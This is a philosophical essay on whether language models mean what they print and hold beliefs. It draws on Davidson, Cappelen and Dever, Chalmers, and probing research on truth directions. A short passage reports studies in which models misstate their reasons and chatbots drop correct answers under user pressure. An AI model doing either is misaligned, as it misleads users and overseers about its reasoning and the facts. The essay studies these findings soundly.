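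Davidson's philosophy gives reason to doubt that a language model could have a virtual world of its own. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (2025) replies to Beatrice Fazi, who holds that language models produce real language by synthesising coherent, self-enclosed worlds. The paper uses Davidson's argument against the idea that different minds could organise reality into separate schemes, and questions whether talk of worlds detached from shared human experience is coherent. On this view, a chatbot's sentence about Madrid is either about the city in Spain or about nothing, because the model has no private Madrid for it to describe.

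Further training with human ratings usually does not supply the missing partner. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, notes that some positions distinguish language models from chatbots trained on feedback. A rater responds to what the model prints, and the model changes as a result. But she is usually responding to the text and to what she already knows, not to a dog that the model can also detect.

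A model that takes images is connected to dogs by more than what people wrote, because dogs helped to cause the photographs in its training data. If a user shows it a picture, it prints "That's a dog" and she replies that it's a wolf, she and the model are responding to the same picture and to each other. It remains unclear whether the model's response is about the animal or about a pattern common to such pictures. A person in doubt could walk round the animal, whereas the model depends on what somebody photographed.

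*Norm Participation Grounds Language* argues that more kinds of data wouldn't be enough. Words are also connected to one another and to actions, and all these connections are normative, meaning they commit speakers to some things and entitle them to others. Someone who calls an animal a dog has committed herself to its being a mammal, and others can challenge her to defend or withdraw the claim. A model could sort pictures perfectly without being committed to anything. This resembles Davidson's condition about error, since a creature with no idea that it could be wrong would have no reason to withdraw a claim.

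Suppose an agent has to rename forty files. It runs a command, receives a message that one file is locked, prints "File 12 is locked" and tries another method. The file's condition caused the agent to print that sentence, and the user can open the folder and check. The agent also changes the files, and those changes affect what it does next. Davidson wanted the interrogator to see responses that depend on events both the interrogator and the machine can observe, and this case comes close. But working with files doesn't bring the agent into contact with dogs, so its word "dog" is no better connected to them than the text-only model's.

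Trying again after a failure also looks like having the idea of a mistake, but a thermostat corrects the temperature by turning the heating back on without any idea of error. An agent that prints "I was wrong about file 12" and then revises its other claims about the folder behaves more like a person changing their mind. Defenders will say that having the idea of a mistake amounts to behaving this way, and opponents will say that the agent has only learned how people write about their mistakes.

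Davidson denied that a computer with sensing devices that could detect dogs meant anything by "That's a dog". A robot with cameras and arms can respond to its owner's pointing and to the dog she is looking at, but having a body doesn't give it a history. If engineers install a language model in the robot, it starts with whatever history the model's training gave it. After a year of living with the dog and being corrected by the owner, it would have the kind of history that Davidson thought Swampman could acquire with time. He considered thoughtfulness a matter of degree, as in a child's development, so there needn't be a particular day when the robot begins to mean something.

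The robot would still need desires. Davidson denied that a computer literally plays chess, because a move must be intentional and a player must at least understand what winning is. Wanting to win also requires other desires that compete with it, and ordinary desires change with experience and fade after repeated frustration. Stone and Stojnić count a chess program's outputs as moves even without that intention. The disagreement affects whether the program is a player, but on either view a knight it places on the wrong square is in an illegal position.

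The same applies to what the robot prints. On its first morning, it may print "That's a dog" when the dog is in front of its camera, without meaning anything by it. If its engineers chose those words to report what the camera detects, they supplied the meaning, as Davidson's programmer did, and the sentence is true.

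## Whether a model could be the believer itself

If the robot believed that there was a dog in front of it, and its sentence expressed that belief, its engineers would no longer have to supply the meaning. The same applies to a chatbot. Davidson argued that nothing is true or false without believers, and a model with beliefs would be a believer. Its outputs would satisfy even the token reading, which links each true or false output to a believer's utterance. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would be true for *s* at *t*, with the model as *s*, and no developer, deployer or user would have to mean anything by the words when the model printed them.

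A model can be the believer only if it has beliefs and the output expresses one of them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about what models can do to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition, so an experiment alone will probably not settle whether models have beliefs.

### Starting from the conversation

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest answer. According to their Whole Hog Thesis, ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that knows, believes, wants and plans things. Their argument starts from what people ordinarily say about chatbots:

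1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. It also accepts corrections, for example when a user points out that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*.
2. These abilities are connected with others. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about the topic, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals.
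3. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever offer the connections in step 2 as good evidence, not as definitions. If we see Jones holding a knife over a corpse, we conclude that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. Likewise, they think that imagining a mindless system that talks just like a person shows only that the evidence could mislead us.

They defend step 1 by arguing that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and would put the success rate well over 99%. Nobody thinks a refrigerator has a mind, for example. Even ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' remarks into questions, didn't fool people for long. A vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA called the exchange "ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

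A success rate like that may come almost entirely from easy cases. Suppose a woman has 10,000 conversations, 9,950 with people and 50 with fluent programs that have no minds. If she assumes that everything that talks fluently has a mind, she is right 99.5% of the time and wrong about every program. Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that we are really good at detecting people, and reply that we also attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But those creatures have minds because their authors gave them minds, so our success with them does little to support the reply.

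Step 1 also depends on what "answers" means. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that the chatbot Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They object that his view makes Claude's success look like a fluke and gives him no reason to consult it again. Yet a pocket calculator's answers aren't flukes, because its design explains its success, and people rely on it without supposing that it knows any arithmetic. A chatbot's training might likewise explain its success.

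Cappelen and Dever would reply that explaining a chatbot's outputs by its training doesn't rule out knowledge, just as explaining people's behavior by their neurons doesn't. They are right, so it doesn't follow that a chatbot knows nothing because it is "just" predicting text. But evidence supports a conclusion only to the extent that the evidence would be surprising if the conclusion were false. Conversation used to be excellent evidence of a mind because things without minds didn't converse. It is weaker evidence of a mind in a system that developers trained on an enormous number of human conversations.

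Stone and Stojnić raise a different objection. They say that we know how ChatGPT works, and they ask what its communicative intentions would be and where exactly Grice and his followers went wrong about intentions. They complain that Cappelen and Dever explore neither question. Once someone has given reasons, based on how a system works, for doubting that it has intentions, a defender needs to say what in the mechanism could be an intention. Cappelen and Dever could reply that people recognised one another's intentions for thousands of years without knowing what intentions consist in, but nobody then had a detailed description of how people work that seemed to leave intentions out.

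### Interpreters who may look inside

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, suggests how to look for an answer, at least for beliefs. Chalmers builds on David Lewis's version of radical interpretation, which, unlike Davidson's, allows the interpreter to look inside the speaker. In a 1974 reply to Davidson, Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including facts about his brain, and wants to know what Karl believes, desires and means.

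Suppose two programs give the same answers in a long test on European capitals. One looks up each question in a list of stored replies. The other has a single internal state that it uses whenever it matters that Madrid is the capital of Spain, whether the question is about embassies or flights or comes from a quiz. Davidson's interpreter can tell the programs apart only by asking questions until one isn't on the list, but Lewis's can also look inside them.

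Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl this way was not a real-life task, because nobody has all the facts about a living brain. Researchers come much closer with an artificial network, because they can record its weights, its inputs and outputs, and every vector it computes on the way. Chalmers proposes that they use these facts, plus facts about the network's surroundings, to build a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgment, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win.

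Such a log has to contain whole propositions, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also has to record the system's attitude toward each proposition, because a program that represents a war as having started is very different from one that has the goal of starting a war.

Chalmers allows for undemanding versions of these attitudes, on which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Engineers can use these versions in their work without first deciding whether machines have minds. A thermostat still wouldn't count as a believer for Davidson, because it lacks the idea of being mistaken.

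### What would count as finding a belief

According to Chalmers, most theories of mental content appeal to the information a state carries, to the way the system uses it, or to both. He raises two further demands when he assesses particular research methods. Together they give a reasonable test for whether a state is a belief that *p*:

- Information: under suitable conditions, such as those of training, the state occurs when *p* is the case.
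- Use: changing the state changes what the system prints and does wherever *p* matters.
- Stability: the state doesn't depend on one particular wording.
- Attitude: the system takes *p* to be true, and isn't just supposing it or aiming at it.

Chalmers describes two older experiments that illustrate the test. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that they could read the contents of each square from its internal vectors. They then altered the vectors so that the network represented a black piece on one square as white. The network's next moves fit the altered board. In this simple setting, the vectors carried information about the board and the network used it.

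In 2022, Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that belief would. But when later researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome should be able to do both, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

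### Probes that separate true from false

Most of the direct evidence comes from probes. A probe is a small formula that researchers fit to a model's internal vectors to find out what they can read from them. To look for truth, they give the model statements they have marked as true or false and record its vector at the end of each one. Let **h** be that vector at some layer, **m** the average of such vectors over the training statements, and **w** a list of weights that the researchers fit. The probe's estimate of how likely the statement is to be true is:

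σ(**w** · (**h** − **m**)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

If the vectors had only two numbers, **w** might be (2, −1). A statement with **h** − **m** = (1, 0.5) would then score 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe would classify it as probably true. Researchers call **w** a truth direction because moving a vector in that direction raises the probe's estimate that the statement is true.

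Early probes, from 2023, separated true from false statements well, but Levinstein and Herrmann tested some of them on sentences containing "not" and found that they did not work well there. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2024 that a simple linear probe trained on one topic could also work on another. Researchers have since studied how far this generalization extends.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of four models. The models had 2 to 9 billion adjustable values, far fewer than those behind the leading chatbots. The simplest statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France", with 1,116 used for fitting and 478 for testing. Other sets contained negations, pairs of facts, counting problems such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", and sums with one, two or three operations.

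They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always gets the order backwards gets 0. These are some of the results for their main model, which has 32 layers:

| Probe fitted to | Tested on | Layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| single facts | negated facts | 4 to 10 | about 0 |
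| sums with one operation | facts, negations and pairs | 25 | 0.96 |
| counting among two cities | counting among five cities | 25 | 0.57 |
| counting among five cities | the same kind of statement | 25 | 0.82 |
| sums with two operations | sums with three operations | 25 | below 0.65 |

The score of about 0 is more informative than 0.5 would have been. In those early layers, the probe seems to have picked up whether a city and a country go together, a feature that marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. By the middle layers, the probe for single facts also worked on negations.

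The counting results are weaker evidence against belief than they look. Chalmers distinguishes lasting beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, from judgments it makes at a given moment, which would show up in its vectors. A woman who knows where Munich, Dortmund and three other cities are can finish reading a sentence about how many of the five are in Germany before she has counted them. She has the beliefs she needs but hasn't yet made the judgment. A model may be at the same stage when a probe reads one vector at the end of the sentence.

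The wording around a statement also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statements about cities, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. A person who believes that Paris is in France still believes it when somebody asks about it. But she may check the sentence when asked and only read it otherwise, and the model could be doing something similar.

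Other recent findings are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models have no consistent truth direction, that more capable models treat a statement and its negation more consistently, and that probes carry over well to new material. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that true and false statements became harder to separate as they were made less like the text in the training data, whichever model, probe or set of statements was used. The amount of training data on a topic didn't explain how well the separation held up for that topic. This result is stronger evidence against stable beliefs than the failures at counting are, because a belief about Paris shouldn't depend on the style of a sentence that mentions it.

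*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such findings. It compares five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and several kinds of lying. Probes fitted to one kind often did badly on another, but a probe fitted to all of them did well. A suitable measure of the angle between two probes' directions predicted almost perfectly how well one would do on the other's material (R² = 0.98). The paper concludes that models contain both general directions and directions specific to one domain. Altering the vectors along the domain-specific directions changed the models' behaviour more effectively than altering them along the general ones.

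The specialised directions may be more interesting for the question of belief. There is no obvious reason why a creature's beliefs about dogs and its beliefs about sums should share an internal mark that means "true". The important question is whether the state that carries the information about dogs also guides what the creature does about them.

### Why tracking the truth may fall short of believing

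The rings of a tree carry precise information about its age, but the tree makes no use of them and believes nothing about how old it is. A probe on its own may find information of this idle kind, which is why altering the vectors is so important. Even then, it can be hard to say which property the state carries information about. Researchers mark statements as true or false by checking the facts. The resulting probe might track:

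- which statements are true,
- which statements people often write, or
- which statements the model takes to be true.

Probes for popularity, truth and belief would all mark "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true, but their results can differ for other claims. For example, the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains appears in large bodies of text more often than its correction, according to *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint. Suppose a model has learned that this is a myth but has also learned the wrong date for a minor battle, which it repeats whenever anyone asks. A probe for popularity would mark the myth as true, and a probe for truth would mark the model's date as false. Only a probe for belief would mark the myth as false and the wrong date as true.

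A probe whose output matched the facts even where the model was consistently wrong would be a poor detector of the model's beliefs. Tests on statements about the locations of well-known cities can't detect this problem, because the model makes few mistakes about them. Testing probes on a model's stable errors would be more informative.

Cappelen and Dever are confident that models have beliefs, but they have a more general doubt about how researchers interpret the parts of a network. Suppose researchers find that one part responds most strongly to an arrangement of pixels that looks to them like a dog's snout, and they conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. The researchers supplied the word "snout", and something about the network would have to make the arrangement represent a snout to it. Similarly, if a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina fired whenever someone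 thought about Aristotle, we wouldn't conclude that she was thinking about Argentina.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that failing to find the right state would not show that a model has no beliefs or doesn't reason. A man might speak using rough shortcuts, while a linguist corrects him until his sentences reliably follow the rules of grammar. Someone who examined only his brain would find the shortcuts but not the rules, yet Cappelen and Dever think he is following the rules. So on their view, probes can neither establish nor refute that a model thinks.

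Internal evidence can still strengthen or weaken the case that a model has beliefs. Researchers supply the word "true" in a probe, but they don't decide whether altering an internal state changes the model's answers, advice and inferences together. If it does, the case for belief is stronger than conversation alone could make it. The case would be weaker if the model used an unrelated state for each wording of a question, whatever we had concluded from talking to it.

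*Language Without Propositions* argues instead that current models have no internal representation of propositions. It says that they represent the meaning of individual tokens (words or parts of words), whereas only whole sentences or propositions can be true or false, and that this is why they make things up. The probe results count against the strong version of this claim. The vector at the end of a sentence can reflect everything before it, and in the middle layers it distinguishes "Paris is in France" from "Paris is not in France". Making things up doesn't show a lack of beliefs either, since people have beliefs and still misremember and invent things. The preprint's argument is stronger where models fail to carry such distinctions over to unfamiliar wordings.

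### When the output and the state disagree

Some studies have found outputs that don't match what else is going on in a model. Poulis and colleagues mention 2023 work by Kevin Liu and others, who documented three kinds of disagreement between probes and outputs. When the outputs were uncertain, the probes' estimates often matched the actual frequency of truths better than the outputs did. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models wrote out their reasoning but often misstated why they had reached their answers. Stone and Stojnić cite a 2024 finding that chatbots often give up correct answers when a user challenges them.

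A chatbot might print "Canberra is the capital of Australia". When the user insists that the capital is Sydney, it prints "You're right, Sydney is the capital of Australia". If researchers showed, by probing and altering its vectors, that the state for Canberra persisted throughout and kept guiding its answers to other questions, they could say that the chatbot had printed something it didn't believe.

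To say so, they must already know what the second sentence means. If the model's belief gave that sentence its content, the sentence would mean that Canberra is the capital, and it would be true. It is false because "Sydney" means Sydney, whatever state the model was in. Human lies work the same way. Davidson can explain them because an interpreter learns what a speaker's words mean from the many occasions when he speaks sincerely, and then recognises the lie as an exception. A model's beliefs could similarly help give its words their meaning over the long run, but they can't determine the content of each output separately.

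### From the model's beliefs to a particular sentence

Role play further separates a model's output from anything it may believe. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot to speak as a medieval astronomer, and it writes "The Sun goes round the Earth once a day". Even if the model has beliefs about astronomy, this sentence doesn't express them. If a pupil copies the sentence into her physics homework without the role-play context, she has still written something false, and her teacher can tell that it is false without knowing what the model believed.

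Someone might say that the helpful assistant is also a character the model plays, and that the beliefs belong to that character. Ordinary answers would then have a believer, though a rather odd one, and the astronomer's answers would have another. Every output would easily get a believer this way, but only because we infer the character's beliefs from the sentences, which must already have content for us to do so.

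Inconsistent answers also make it unclear what, if anything, a model believes. Guinzburg's chatbot told her that it was reading every word of her essays, and later that it hadn't been able to retrieve the full text of one of them. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity will hesitate to attribute either belief to it. Chalmers suggests that when a model's verdict changes with the prompt, the model may be making different judgments at different times without any stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. But if the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, that suggests a false belief.

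Suppose that ten users ask when the bridge in a small town opened. The model prints "1931" to six of them and "1934", the correct year, to four. This doesn't show that the model is 60% confident in 1931, because the frequency also depends on the sampling temperature engineers chose. If they raised it, the model would name Barcelona as the capital of Spain more often without having become less sure of the capital.

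The model may therefore have no belief about when the bridge opened. If an output could be true or false only by expressing a belief, none of the ten answers would be true or false. Yet four of the users have the right year and six have the wrong one. We can check the answers without determining whether the model has such a belief, which is much harder.

Even a stable, sincere belief would have to get its content from somewhere. Cappelen and Dever give the example of Alex, who thinks that quarks come in three colours. She can think this only because she learned the words from others, so the content of her thought seems to be derived from them. They argue that the content of her perceptual beliefs is also derived, since evolution shaped what her senses represent. They conclude that a chatbot's beliefs could have derived content too, as hers do.

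That is a fair defence of the claim that models could have beliefs, but it makes those beliefs less independent of people. The models from Hale and Moor had identical weights, so any probe would give the same reading for both when they printed "Ann Lee was born in 1950". Yet if they had beliefs, one model's would be true and the other's false, as their outputs were. Chalmers accepts that an interpreter may need facts about a system's surroundings. Alternatively, he suggests describing beliefs by a narrower content that depends only on what is inside the system, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". For Ann Lee, that might be "the baker on the island was born in 1950". Both models would share this content, but it is neither true nor false until someone specifies the island.

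A model with beliefs could therefore print a true sentence about Hale's baker even if no person meant or read it at the time, but only if people had written about her before. If their use of the name already connects the printed words to her, as defenders of inherited meaning think, the model's belief adds nothing to what the sentence means.

A model's internal state could help settle what its sentence means where the inherited meanings leave a choice open. Suppose a chatbot with a camera prints "A bat is stuck in the window", with no earlier conversation to show which kind of bat it is. Researchers find a state that carries the information that an animal is there, leads to the sentence, and makes the model recommend calling a wildlife rescue service. When they replace it with the state for sports equipment, the model prints the same sentence but recommends a ladder. The first state would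 then play the same causal role as Sita's concept of the mammal when she says those words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye count the causal role of such a thought as an implicit intention, so they would need a further reason to deny that the chatbot's sentence was about the animal.
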